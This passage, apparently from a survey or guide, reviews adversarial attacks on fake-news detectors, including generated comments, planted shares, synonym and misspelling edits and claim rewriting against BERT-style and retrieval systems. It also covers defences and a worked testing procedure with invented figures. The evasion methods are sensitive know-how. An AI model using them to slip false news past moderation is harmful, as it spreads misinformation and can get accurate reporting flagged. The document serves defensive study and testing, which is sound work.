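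Tahmasebi and colleagues' own detector, AdSent, uses a language model to neutralise the tone of every article it trains on or labels. Its F1 on neutral articles was 87.8 for politics and 78.3 for celebrities, and it also beat SheepDog on the publisher-style attacks. But AdSent uses a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, while SheepDog uses the much smaller RoBERTa, so AdSent's advantage could come from its training method, its size or both. Neutralising the tone also cannot help detect false statements that already sound neutral.

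### Planted comments

If a detector also uses readers' comments, an attacker who has no control over the article can try to fool it with just an account that can post. Le, Wang and Lee (2020), in *MALCOM*, trained a program to write comments that make a detector label an article real. One part of the program keeps the comments fluent and on topic, and another adjusts them until they fool a substitute detector, a GRU recurrent network.

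Le and colleagues tested five detectors, three of them with recurrent parts, on celebrity news from GossipCop and Twitter rumours from PHEME. The success rate is the share of articles that the detector labelled real after the attack. In each cell, the first figure is for GossipCop and the second for PHEME.

| Detector | Baseline | Human comment copied from a related article | MALCOM comment |
|---|---|---|---|
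| GRU, white-box | 42% / 53% | 50% / 78% | 98% / 97% |
| GRU, black-box | 51% / 51% | 69% / 78% | 96% / 89% |
| CSI without user data, black-box | 52% / 61% | 67% / 82% | 91% / 89% |
| dEFEND with comments, black-box | 65% / 54% | 80% / 64% | 91% / 76% |

The baselines were already 42 to 65 per cent, so the comments did not cause all of the reported success. Against dEFEND on PHEME, for instance, MALCOM added 22 percentage points to the baseline. Simply copying a human comment from a similar real article had a considerable effect in most tests, so these networks are vulnerable partly because they give great weight to ordinary comments.

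The comments need not be about whether the story is true. In one example, the comment "he's a conservative from a few months ago" made a recurrent detector label a genuine *Guardian* story as fake. When Le and colleagues trained the program to discredit real news, it succeeded in 92 to 95 per cent of white-box tests. Someone could use such comments to get a competitor's accurate reporting flagged.

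The figures in the table are for newly published articles with no other comments. When an article already had comments, MALCOM succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time if the attacker added four comments for every ten existing ones. Filters for misspellings and off-topic remarks removed many comments from older attacks but few of MALCOM's. The filters also removed about a third of the copied human comments.

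More than 100 online workers tried to recognise the generated comments. When shown one comment at a time, they identified machine-written ones correctly 61 per cent of the time. Le and colleagues found no statistically significant difference from guessing, but with only 46 responses the test could easily have missed a moderate ability to recognise them.

The attack was easier than it might be in practice because the detectors were weak, with accuracies between 61 and 78 per cent, and the substitute detector had the same training data as the real ones. Le and colleagues justify the shared data by noting that reliable fake-news labels are scarce and often public, and they recommend that platforms collect their own. They did not test how well the comments transfer when the training data differs.

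### Planted shares

Other detectors use data on who shared which posts. A graph neural network starts with a numerical description of each post and each user, then combines each description with those of its neighbours. A post's neighbours are the users who shared it, and a user's neighbours are the posts they shared. A fake post therefore looks more credible if the people who shared it also share reliable news.

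Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, simulated an attacker who uses this effect. The attacker controls a limited number of accounts and can only add shares, not delete them or edit a post. There are three types of account:

| Account | History in the data | New shares per account | Accounts, PolitiFact | Accounts, GossipCop |
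|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | One shared post | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cyborg (part human, part automated) | More than 10 | 3 | 50 | 500 |
| Paid human | More than 20, all real news | 5 | 20 | 100 |

On PolitiFact, the attack could add at most 350 shares to a network with more than a million. In the main test, accounts that had already shared the target post then shared other posts, which is harder to notice than a sudden wave of support for the target. A program learned by trial and error which shares to add. It had access to the whole sharing graph and the type of network used by the detector, but not the detector's parameters.

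The table shows the share of fake posts that each detector labelled real after the attack. The three networks differ mainly in how they combine information from neighbours.

| Network | PolitiFact, random shares | PolitiFact, learned attack | GossipCop, random shares | GossipCop, learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 45% | 92% | 28% | 64% |
| GAT | 14% | 33% | 6% | 21% |
| GraphSAGE | 13% | 28% | 25% | 36% |

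These rates apparently include posts the detector had already labelled wrongly. GAT's accuracy on PolitiFact was 86 per cent before any attack, so its 14 per cent rate under random shares may mean that those shares had no effect. The learned attack did have an effect, but only GCN failed on most of the fake posts. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that traces GCN's weakness to the way it averages over neighbours. Using another type of graph network would therefore remove much of the problem, at least against this attacker.

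Neither attack study shows how planted shares would affect a recurrent detector. Le and colleagues removed the user data from CSI, and Wang and colleagues tested only graph networks. The full version of CSI averages the suspicion scores of everyone who posted about a story, which could make it vulnerable in a similar way. If ten users have an average score of 0.8 and ten credible-looking accounts, each with a score of 0.1, also post the story, the average falls to 0.45. The effect on CSI's final answer depends on how much weight it gives the average.

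Popular posts were much harder to manipulate, because a few new shares make little difference to a post that already has many. When the attacker used only the paid human accounts, GCN mislabelled 30 per cent of the fake posts in the PolitiFact data that had fewer than ten shares, but 6 per cent of those with at least 100.

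## Defences and how well they hold

A defence should reduce accuracy on ordinary news only slightly and still work when the attacker knows about it. Published tests tend to cover the first requirement better, because researchers often test a new defence only against attack programs that existed before it.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on articles as their authors wrote them. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the most damaging version of each article. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulates this as a min-max problem:

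min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x* in S(x) of L(θ, x*, y) ]

Here θ is the network's parameters, L is the loss and S(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the defender expects. The inner maximisation finds the version in S(x) with the highest loss, as an attacker would, and the outer minimisation trains the network to reduce that loss. The defender has to choose S(x) before training, so the training may not help against other kinds of edit.

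The inner search is slow for text. TextFooler needed about 3,300 queries per news article. At that rate, attacking all 60,235 training articles of the BODEGA network in each of ten passes would take about two billion queries. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, avoid the search by shifting the word vectors instead of replacing words. If s is the list of word vectors in a text, the shift is

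r = −ε × g / ‖g‖, where g is the gradient of log p(y | s) with respect to s.

The gradient gives the direction in which the correct label's probability changes fastest, and ε sets the length of the shift.

For a small invented example, take an article labelled fake that consists of one word with the vector s = (0.20, 0.35). The network has no recurrent layer and multiplies the vector by the weights w = (3, 4). One training step then has three parts:

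1. The score is 3 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.35 = 2.0. The sigmoid turns this into a probability of 0.88 for "fake", with a loss of 0.13.
2. The gradient points in the direction of w, which has length 5. With ε = 0.2, the shift is −0.2 × (3/5, 4/5) = (−0.12, −0.16). The shifted vector is (0.08, 0.19), the score falls to 1.0 and the probability to 0.73, and the loss rises to 0.31.
3. The program adds the two losses and adjusts w and s to reduce the sum. With a step size of 0.1, w hardly changes, but s becomes about (0.32, 0.51) and its score rises to 2.98. The worst shift of the same length now lowers the score only to 1.97, which gives a probability of 0.88.

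In the LSTM used by Miyato and colleagues, the program shifts all the word vectors of a text at once and calculates the gradient back through the recurrent steps. A network could make every shift harmless by lengthening all its vectors, so Miyato and colleagues rescale them to a standard size.

Adversarial training improved the LSTM's accuracy on unaltered text. Its error rate fell from 7.39 to 6.21 per cent on film reviews and from 7.40 to 7.12 per cent on classifying Reuters articles by topic. Random shifts helped less, lowering the error on film reviews only to 7.20 per cent. *Transformer-based Language Model Fine-tuning Methods for COVID-19 Fake News Detection* (2021) also uses adversarial training to make a detector work better on new items.

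But Miyato and colleagues explicitly do not offer the method as a defence, because a shifted vector matches no actual word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the word vectors. An attacker who replaces a whole word may also move its vector much farther than ε.

In later tests, adversarially trained models were still vulnerable to attack. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) examines transformers trained with two adversarial methods, FreeLB and InfoBERT. On film reviews, they were about 92 per cent accurate on unaltered text but only 21 to 29 per cent accurate under TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and a third attack. The paper's defence randomises the network's internal representation of a text, which makes the outputs less useful to an attack program. It raised accuracy under attack to between 41 and 52 per cent and lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by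 less than half a percentage point. However, all three attacks predate this defence, and an attacker who knew about the randomness could submit each text several times and average the outputs.

Other researchers train on texts with actual word changes. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) reports that such methods mostly reduce accuracy by less than 1 per cent. Its own method reduced the success rate of a single-word attack by 30.4 per cent against BERT and 21.2 per cent against DistilBERT. Park and colleagues train on texts rewritten in different styles, and keep several different rewriting instructions in each round to vary the training texts.

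The RoBERTa model in the 2024 CheckThat! task had also trained on attacked texts. The competing teams could query it directly, and most teams still changed all of its answers about claims, although usually by changing the claims' meaning too. *Deepfake Text Detection* (2022), which studies programs that recognise machine-written text, finds that training against a specific attack is effective but that defenders may have to repeat it often as attackers adapt. This would add to the retraining that new topics already require.

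### Repairing the text before classification

A defender can also correct the classifier's input without changing the classifier. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) places a word recogniser, a small BiLSTM, in front of a classifier. For each word, the recogniser receives the first letter, the last letter and a count of each letter in between, so "reservior" and "reservoir" produce the same input. A dropped or added letter changes the counts slightly, and the recogniser then uses the rest of the sentence to work out the word. Pruthi and colleagues trained it to restore text that they had misspelled at random.

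The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. When it cannot identify a word, it can pass the word on unchanged, use a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or replace the word with a neutral one such as "a".

Pruthi and colleagues tested the system on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Their attack tried every permitted one-letter edit on the classifier and recogniser together, so it also searched for weaknesses in the defence. It could swap, drop, add or replace letters inside words of at least four letters. The table gives accuracy in per cent under the most damaging edits the attack found.

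| Classifier | Defence | Unaltered | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| BERT | Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| BERT | Ordinary spell checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| BERT | Recogniser with second recogniser | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| BERT | Recogniser with neutral word | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| BiLSTM | None | 79.2 | 58.6 | 40.2 |
| BiLSTM | Recogniser with neutral word | 80.1 | 63.2 | 54.0 |

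Adversarial training barely helped because the classifier became robust to the misspellings it had trained on but not to misspellings of other words. The recogniser helped BERT far more than the BiLSTM, which had lost less accuracy to the misspellings.

The system was most accurate with the second recogniser, getting 6.9 per cent of misspelled words wrong, compared with 10.6 per cent when it used a neutral word. But the neutral word made BERT more robust, because many different misspellings then produce the same input, which leaves the attacker fewer versions to choose from.

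Replacing unknown words with a neutral word can reduce accuracy on unaltered text. In a second task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same, it lowered BERT's accuracy from 89 to 84 per cent because the recogniser replaced some correctly spelled names. News contains many new names, so passing unknown words on unchanged would probably suit a fake-news detector better. In the same task, doing so did not lower accuracy on unaltered text, and accuracy after one edit was 84.5 per cent, compared with 60 per cent without a defence.

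These attacks left the first and last letters unchanged and did not use look-alike characters, which three of the CheckThat! teams relied on. *BERT-Defense* (2021) covers a wider range of spelling attacks. To correct a misspelling, it combines the number of letter changes needed to reach each known word with BERT's estimate of how well that word fits the sentence. It does much better than Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser on these attacks, although it was not trained on any of them.

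A spelling corrector can't undo a synonym substitution, because the new word is spelled correctly. *Robustifying Language Models with Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) describes a defence that repairs whole words before classification. It reversed 75 to 80 per cent of successful TextFooler attacks and 65 to 70 per cent of successful attacks by PWWS, which takes synonyms from a dictionary. On unaltered sentences, 98 to 99 per cent of correct answers stayed correct.

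In the paper's results on news topics, the repair worked best on texts that had only just fooled the classifier. The average loss after a TextFooler attack was 1.28 where the repair succeeded and 2.24 where it failed, which correspond to probabilities of roughly 28 and 11 per cent for the correct label. TextFooler stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes, but an attacker who expected a repair could keep editing and would probably defeat it more often.

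### Guarantees for recurrent networks

Surviving a few attack programs does not prove that a network will withstand every other edit. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) offer such a proof for one type of attack, in which every word may be replaced with one of up to eight similar words on a fixed list. Half the film reviews they used have at least 10^31 permitted versions, far too many to test, so they calculate an interval that must contain the network's output for every version.

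Suppose the permitted replacements for "secretly" are "quietly" and "covertly", and that each word vector has two numbers:

| Word | x₁ | x₂ | z = 2x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| secretly | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| quietly | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| covertly | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The interval for x₁ is [0.4, 0.6] and the interval for x₂ is [0.1, 0.5]. A layer computes z and then tanh(z). The lowest value z could have combines the smallest x₁ with the largest x₂, because x₂ has a negative weight: 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. The highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Since tanh always rises, the layer's output must lie between tanh(0.3) = 0.29 and tanh(1.1) = 0.80. For a layer with weights a and offset b, and inputs between l and u, the general rule is:

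centre = a · (l + u) / 2 + b

half-width = |a| · (u − l) / 2

The next layer takes this interval as input, and the calculation continues up to the final probability. If the whole final interval lies on the correct side of the decision threshold, no permitted combination of words can change the answer. This holds even if the attacker has all the network's parameters.

The interval is wider than it needs to be. In the table, z never exceeds 1.0, but the calculation allows 1.1 because it combines the x₁ of "secretly" with the x₂ of "covertly". A recurrent network carries this excess into the next step, which adds more. The gates of an LSTM make it worse because they multiply one interval by another. If a memory value lies in [0.4, 0.6] and the forget gate in [0.7, 0.9], the product lies in [0.28, 0.54]. The width has grown from 0.20 to 0.26, although multiplying by any single gate value below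 1 would have reduced it. Over a long text, the interval can become so wide that it includes both labels. The method then gives no guarantee, even if no permitted version would change the answer.

To keep the intervals narrow, Jia and colleagues include them in the training loss:

loss = (1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the loss

The number κ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the worst case. Training starts with small intervals and gradually widens them to full size. Each pass through the data takes two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

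The table gives results for 1,000 film reviews. The first figure in each cell is accuracy under a genetic attack, and the second is the share of reviews that the network is guaranteed to classify correctly in every permitted version.

| Training | Averaged word vectors | Convolutional network | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.6% / 0.8% | 7.9% / 0.1% | 6.9% / 0.0% |
| With randomly altered copies | 34.6% / 3.5% | 35.2% / 0.3% | 33.0% / 0.0% |
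| With interval bounds | 70.5% / 68.9% | 75.0% / 74.2% | 64.7% / 63.0% |

The BiLSTM's accuracy under the genetic attack rose by almost 58 points, and the small gap between 64.7 and 63.0 per cent means that a better attack of the same type could lower it only slightly further. It still did worse than the other two networks, which Jia and colleagues attribute to the long chain of calculations in recurrent networks. They also showed that an LSTM trained with interval bounds could remember the first word of a sequence, whatever words followed it. Those sequences had at most ten words, though, and a news article has several hundred.

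Jia and colleagues report that training for the guarantee lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered text from 89 to 81 per cent. If a fake-news detector's false-alarm rate rose by a similar amount, false alarms would far outnumber correct flags wherever fakes are rare. However, the remaining weak spots were easier to recognise. The network had been more than 70 per cent confident of its original answer in only 14 per cent of the cases where the attack still worked, compared with 92 per cent after ordinary training. A newsroom could therefore send the uncertain cases to a person.

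Jia and colleagues measured these guarantees on film reviews and on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but they tested the BiLSTM only on the reviews. The guarantees don't cover added or deleted words, misspellings or rewritten sentences. The list of similar words would also need more care for news, because a detector with a guarantee covering the change from "east Aleppo" to "south Aleppo" would have to give both versions the same label.

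### Account histories instead of text

Defenders can also use information that editing the text does not change. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared two random forests that separate automated Twitter accounts from human ones. One used 12 measurements of the profile description and a sample post. The other used 24 measurements of the account, including its age, posts per day and ratio of accounts followed to followers. The dataset had 2,432 accounts, 43 per cent of them bots.

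Katyal then made the bots' posts look more human by removing excess links, hashtags and mentions and reducing capitals and repeated punctuation. The text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the behaviour-based classifier's stayed at 0.981. When Katyal replaced the text measurements themselves with values typical of people, the text classifier's AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing.

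The behaviour-based result could not have changed, because the test altered only text and none of the 24 measurements depends on the posts' text. The test shows that the two kinds of signal are separate, but not what happens when an attacker changes an account's behaviour. Katyal argues that changing behaviour is harder than changing text, since nobody can backdate an account, but acknowledges that people can buy old ones. The planted comments and shares described in the previous section show that attackers can manipulate social signals too.

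The data is from 2017 and 2018, when 46 per cent of the human accounts but only 1 per cent of the bots had a verified badge. Twitter, now X, has since begun selling verification, so a badge is weaker evidence today that an account is human. Bot detection is also a different task from fake-news detection, because people share false stories and bots share true ones. An account's history may help decide which posts to check first, but it cannot show whether they are true.

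### Looking up evidence

The only defence that directly addresses the missing facts is to let the detector search for them. Wei and colleagues surveyed this work in July 2026. A typical system from 2025 or 2026 splits a claim into smaller statements, searches for documents about each one, judges whether they support or contradict it, and combines the results into a verdict. Some systems divide these steps among several language models, or have the models argue for opposite verdicts to expose weak evidence. Such a system could look for council records of the reservoir sale, or find the console's price. Researchers have misled these systems too, by rewriting the claims.

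Wei and colleagues' survey compares the designs but gives no accuracy figures, so it does not show how much retrieval improves accuracy or how much accuracy it loses on unaltered claims. Retrieval will probably find little about an event in its first hour, when a false report may already be spreading.

The documents also need safeguards, since a relevant document may be unreliable. Some systems rate the credibility of each source. Others check the claim against each document separately and then combine the verdicts, which reduces the influence of a single planted document. If four of five documents contradict a false claim and the fifth was planted to support it, the system can still reach the right verdict, but this protection weakens as more documents are planted.

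Across the field, Wei and colleagues find that defences mainly cover known, local attacks, while newer attacks adapt to the defence and continue over longer periods. They found defences aimed at restyled articles and invented comments, for example, but none aimed directly at long-running coordinated campaigns or at interference with the search stage. Many of the stronger methods also require too many resources to run on every item, so Wei and colleagues suggest using the most thorough checks, including human review, only for high-risk cases.

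### Whether newer networks solve the problem

There is some evidence that these failures come from an outdated design. The BiLSTM was the easiest target in most of the BODEGA tests, and in Jia and colleagues' experiments it had the lowest accuracy even after training with interval bounds.

Models without recurrence were also vulnerable in Jia and colleagues' tests. After ordinary training, their convolutional network and a model that averaged word vectors were both less than 10 per cent accurate under attack, much like the BiLSTM. Even with adversarial training, transformers fell below 30 per cent on film reviews.

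In Pruthi and colleagues' tests, one edit lowered the score of BERT, the newer network, by 44.5 points and that of the BiLSTM by 20.6. Their BiLSTM read whole words and treated nearly all misspellings as the same unknown word, whereas BERT split each one into different pieces, which gave the attacker more inputs to try. The BODEGA BiLSTM uses BERT's word pieces, so it lacks the protection of reading whole words.

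Transformers are usually more accurate than recurrent networks, but a transformer that receives only the text cannot look anything up either. Wei and colleagues conclude that a better language model alone is not enough even for systems that can look things up, because attackers can also target the documents and tools those systems depend on.

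## How to test a detector before relying on it

Using an untested detector is unsafe, even if it has a newer network or a known defence. Przybyła and colleagues recommend testing every content filter before deployment, with real data and the best available attacks. The procedure below starts with the tests that take the least effort, so that a bad detector fails early.

All the steps use the same example, which is invented, including its figures. A small fact-checking organisation has trained a BiLSTM on 32,000 articles. The detector is 99 per cent accurate on a random split with 4,000 test articles, half of them fake.

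### State the use and the adversary

The team begins by writing down what the detector is for. It will choose which articles two fact-checkers examine. About 2,000 articles a day come from websites that nobody has rated, and the fact-checkers can examine about 100 a day together. For rated websites, a list of ratings would do instead of a detector. Readers can also paste an article into a public web page and see its score.

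To estimate the base rate, the fact-checkers spend ten days examining a random sample of 1,000 articles and find ten fakes. The base rate is therefore about 1 per cent, but with so few fakes in the sample it could be between 0.5 and 1.8 per cent.

The team then describes the adversary's goal, knowledge and number of attempts. Here, the adversary publishes fake articles and wants to keep them from reaching the fact-checkers. The adversary knows the type of network the organisation uses but not its parameters, and can test different wordings on the public page.

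Social-media companies do not disclose how many posts they accept from one user. Przybyła and colleagues cite estimates of 10 to 100 posts a day and allowed their attack programs 50 queries per item. The team sets the same limit for its tests and for each user of the web page.

### Look for shortcuts

Verma recommends several quick checks for datasets that, like ISOT, take their real and fake articles from different publishers. All the tests with linear classifiers in that audit took about twelve minutes on one ordinary processor. The team runs three of the checks:

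| Check | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Train a simple classifier on the section name and date alone | 88% accurate |
| Train the BiLSTM on 2 per cent of the training articles (640) | 93% accurate |
| Count test articles that also appear in the training set | 480 of 4,000 (12%) |

Without the duplicates, the BiLSTM's accuracy is still 98.9 per cent. But the real and fake articles clearly differ in ways unrelated to truth, so the team cannot treat the high score as evidence that the detector will work on other websites. The other two results do not prove that the BiLSTM relies on a shortcut, because it never received the section names and some legitimate tasks are easy to learn from a few hundred examples.

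### Change the publishers, topics and dates

The team next trains the detector on articles from some publishers and tests it on articles from the rest. It repeats this with five different splits of the publishers, because results can depend heavily on which ones it leaves out of training.

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the detector catches 80 per cent of the new publishers' fakes but flags 10 per cent of their real articles. On a typical day it would flag 16 fakes and 198 real articles, about twice as many as the fact-checkers can examine. The team therefore raises the threshold to 0.9. It chooses this value using a separate group of publishers, so the test articles do not influence the choice.

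| Test articles | Fakes caught | Real articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 96% | 0.3% |
| Later dates, same publishers | 94% | 0.6% |
| New topics, same publishers | 86% | 2% |
| New publishers, later dates | 65% | 4% |

The last row applies here because the detector will process articles from unrated websites. The 65 per cent is an average of five selections, which range from 52 to 78 per cent. An organisation that wanted to classify new articles from familiar publishers could reasonably use the second row.

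### Attack the detector with a fixed number of queries

The BODEGA software can run ready-made attacks on any detector that chooses between two labels. The tester has to choose attacks that suit the query limit, because unsuitable ones can make a vulnerable detector look secure. In the 50-query tests by Przybyła and colleagues, neither BERT-ATTACK nor BeamAttack, the TextTrojaners team's program, changed a BERT detector's answer on any news article. A version of BERT-ATTACK that picked words at random, instead of using queries to rank them, succeeded on 11 per cent of the articles, and simple rewriting by a language model succeeded on 30 per cent.

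The ranking of attacks also changes with the query limit. On average across all tasks and detectors, the rewriting attacks did better with 10 to 100 queries, and BeamAttack did better only with 250. If the organisation later allows more attempts on its web page, it will need to repeat the test with other attacks.

For the hypothetical detector, the team runs targeted attacks on 200 fake articles from new publishers, all of which the detector flags at the threshold of 0.9. The best attack lowers the scores of 70 (35 per cent) below the threshold within 50 queries.

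The team has to run this test at the threshold it will actually use, because the higher threshold that spared the fact-checkers many false alarms also makes evasion easier for the publisher. Suppose a fake article has a score of 0.95, which is a log-odds of 2.94. The publisher must lower the log-odds by 2.94 to get the score below 0.5, but by only 0.75 to get it below 0.9.

### Have people check the edits

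An attack that pushes an article below the threshold succeeds only if the article still makes the same false claim. The human check in the 2024 CheckThat! task, which Przybyła and colleagues organised, is a workable model. Judges could also mark an edit as nonsense, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. One judge came from a competing team and the other from the organisers. The organisers asked for about an hour's work per 100 pairs of short claims, and full articles would take longer.

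In the invented case, two judges compare the 70 successful edits with the originals, and a third settles disagreements. They find that 49 still make the same false claim. The confirmed success rate is therefore 49 out of 200, or about 25 per cent, with a margin of error of six percentage points. Without this check, the team would have reported 35 per cent.

### Let people attack the detector

Attack programs make only the kinds of edit they were programmed to make. In red-teaming, people act as the adversary and can try anything the rules allow. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes an early public contest of this kind, Build It Break It. "Builders" supplied language programs, and "breakers" made small changes to sentences so that a program would get one version right and the other wrong.

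The main task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Four teams attacked six programs, none of which was an LSTM. The organisers had added three of the six. Each program broke on 24 to 29 per cent of the sentence pairs.

The breakers' scores combined the share of pairs that broke each program with that program's ordinary accuracy. Two teams that used knowledge of language to plan their changes scored 31.2 and 28.7, while two that generated most of theirs automatically scored 19.3 and 7.5. In one successful pair, the original sentence called a film "a little too willing" to indulge itself, and the altered one called it "just willing enough". The change turned criticism into praise, but all six programs still classified the altered sentence as negative.

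The comparison suggests that people find weaknesses that programs miss, but it covers only four teams. The breakers also labelled their own sentences, and Ettinger and colleagues later found some of those labels questionable. They recommend having outsiders check disputed labels.

A second task, finding the part of a sentence that answers a question, attracted one breaker team and no outside builders. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the low turnout to the short timetable, which was hardest on the builders. They also suspect that people may be reluctant to submit work for others to break, and suggest allowing anonymous entries. These reasons explain the lack of builders better than the lack of breakers.

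*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar contest for programs that check claims against Wikipedia, with a third phase in which teams could repair their programs. Attackers could submit up to 1,000 new claims, divided equally between true, false and unverifiable ones. Three attack teams qualified, and another did not because all its claims were unverifiable. Only one team submitted a repair. The paper does not explain the low numbers, but the work was demanding.

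The attackers could try out 50 claims twice a day on eight programs. The organisers checked the submitted claims and reduced an attack's score if some were ungrammatical or had the wrong label:

attack score = share of correct claims × average loss caused

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) lists both parts of the score for the winning team, TMLab. About 84.8 per cent of its claims were correct and the average loss was 78.8 points, so its score was 0.848 × 78.8 = 66.8. Under this rule, a team gains little from claims whose labels are wrong.

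All eight programs scored lower on the attackers' claims, and their ranking changed. DOMLIN fell from 68.5 per cent on ordinary claims, the highest score, to 35.8 per cent under attack. Papelo had the second-lowest score on ordinary claims, 57.4 per cent, but the highest under attack, 37.3 per cent. To score on a claim, a program had to give the right label and, if the claim was verifiable, find the right evidence. One effective attack replaced dates with simple arithmetic, such as "4 years before 2005" for "in 2001".

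The team that repaired its program raised its score under attack from 32.9 to 36.6 per cent. The organisers had released half of the attack claims and kept the rest for the final test, to prevent repairs that worked only on claims the team had already seen.

The fact-checking organisation can use the same approach on a small scale. Three journalists each take 20 fakes that the detector has flagged and get 50 attempts at each. Colleagues confirm that 27 of the 60 articles fall below the threshold and keep their false claim. That is 45 per cent, although with so few articles the true rate could be from about 32 to 58 per cent.

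Fourteen of the 27 successes exploit the detector's 512-token limit, which none of the attack programs had done. The team could fix this by scoring long articles in sections, but it would then have to repeat the earlier tests, because a detector that scores more text may also raise more false alarms.

### Objections to adversarial testing

Few publishers would query a detector hundreds of times, but BERT-ATTACK needed an average of 488 queries per news article against the BODEGA BiLSTM. Real platforms also usually show a user only whether they have accepted a post, not a probability. Limiting the test to 50 queries makes it more realistic, but it still gives the attacker probabilities. The organisation could make real attacks harder by removing the exact score from its web page.

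A low query limit does not rule out every attack. Przybyła and colleagues point out that an attacker can learn from earlier attempts on the same detector and then need far fewer queries for each new article. If the detector is openly available, an attacker can run a private copy without a limit.

There is little direct evidence of how often publishers evade detectors, partly because platforms reveal little about their automated moderation. Przybyła and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a false warning of radioactive dust "approaching" gets past a filter when "approaching" is changed to "coming". Similar warnings did circulate in Poland in 2020. NBC News reported in July 2021 that anti-vaccine groups on Facebook had adopted code words and names such as "Dance Party" to avoid moderation. This shows that people change their wording to avoid moderation, but not that they use attack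 programs.

Researchers cannot easily fill this gap by attacking live platforms. Przybyła and colleagues argue that such tests would be illegal in most countries and could spread misinformation if they succeeded.

It is also true that an attack's success rate does not show how often attacks happen. The team can deal with this by calculating the effect for different attack rates. If r is the share of fakes caught without an attack, a the success rate of attacks on flagged fakes, and q the share of fakes whose publishers use the attack, then:

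share of fakes caught = r × (1 − q × a)

With r = 0.65 and a = 0.245, the detector catches 63 per cent of fakes if one publisher in ten attacks it, and 49 per cent if all of them do. Attacks at the lower rate would matter far less than the move to new publishers, which had already cut the share of fakes caught from 96 to 65 per cent. But this calculation weights every fake equally, and the publishers who try hardest to avoid detection may have the largest audiences.

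Publishing attack methods could help attackers. Przybyła and colleagues released their code but designed the attack to need a continuous score, which platforms have and ordinary users do not. This offers some protection, but not against someone with a copy of the detector or a good substitute. An organisation testing its own detector can publish the success rates and share the successful texts only with its developers.

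The strongest argument for testing a detector less is that it only sorts articles for people to check. Przybyła and colleagues agree that such a detector is likely to be more robust than one that makes the final decision, because people notice many of the manipulations.

Human review of flagged articles can correct false alarms but not missed fakes, because nobody examines the articles that the detector doesn't flag. In the invented example, the detector flags 92 articles a day, and the fact-checkers have time for eight more. Seven fakes remain among the other 1,908 articles, so eight random checks a day would find one about every 34 days. The detector therefore still needs to be tested for missed fakes. The spare checks would probably be more useful on widely shared articles.

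### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess systemic risks at least once a year, including risks to elections, public debate and freedom of expression. They must consider how their content-moderation systems affect these risks and how people might manipulate the service. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks, for example by testing and adapting their algorithms, and Article 37 requires an independent audit every year.

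A fake-news detector that such a platform uses for moderation therefore falls within the risk assessment, even though most false news is legal. But these articles do not require tests on new publishers, adversarial tests or a minimum accuracy. Article 15 requires many online services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The public would learn very little from a single accuracy figure measured on a random split.

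The Act does not impose these duties on the invented organisation, which does not run a platform. It also does not require researchers to test a detector before publishing a paper about it.

### Report what users can expect

Measures that ignore the threshold, such as AUC, can hide serious problems. In Verma's test on new topics, the best linear classifier still had an AUC of 0.987, but about 30 per cent of the articles it flagged were real. Verma recommends reporting results at the threshold in use as well as a ranking measure.

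At its threshold of 0.9, the invented detector would flag 13 of the 20 fakes in a day's 2,000 articles and about 79 of the 1,980 real ones. Its precision would be 13/92, or about 14 per cent. Even if the two error rates are exactly right, precision could range from 8 to 23 per cent because the base rate is uncertain.

The detector is about 96 per cent accurate on this stream, while a program that flags nothing would be 99 per cent accurate. The detector is still useful to the fact-checkers, who would find only about one fake in 92 articles chosen at random. But if it were used to remove articles automatically, it would delete about six real articles for every fake.

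How the organisation presents these results to readers also matters. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study of 291 participants in the United States. They saw news headlines in simulated social-media posts, some labelled by an AI fact-checker and others by human fact-checkers. A "false" label cited contradicting evidence, pointed to suspicious wording or gave no explanation.

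Participants trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally. They assumed that AI was objective and accurate but also distrusted it for lacking human judgement, and these views offset each other. They preferred some explanation to none. The study did not test accuracy claims or show that people believe wrong labels, so it is only indirect evidence about the harm from an inflated figure. But if readers tend to assume that AI is accurate, "99 per cent accurate" is likely to strengthen that belief, and they cannot easily tell that the figure comes from tests on familiar publishers.

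On its web page, the organisation could replace that claim with three sentences: "About one in seven articles that this program flags is fake. It misses about a third of fakes from new websites. It assesses wording and cannot check facts." The fuller result for staff fits on one page:

| Invented BiLSTM detector | Test result |
|---|---|
| Suitable use | Choosing articles from unrated websites for two fact-checkers |
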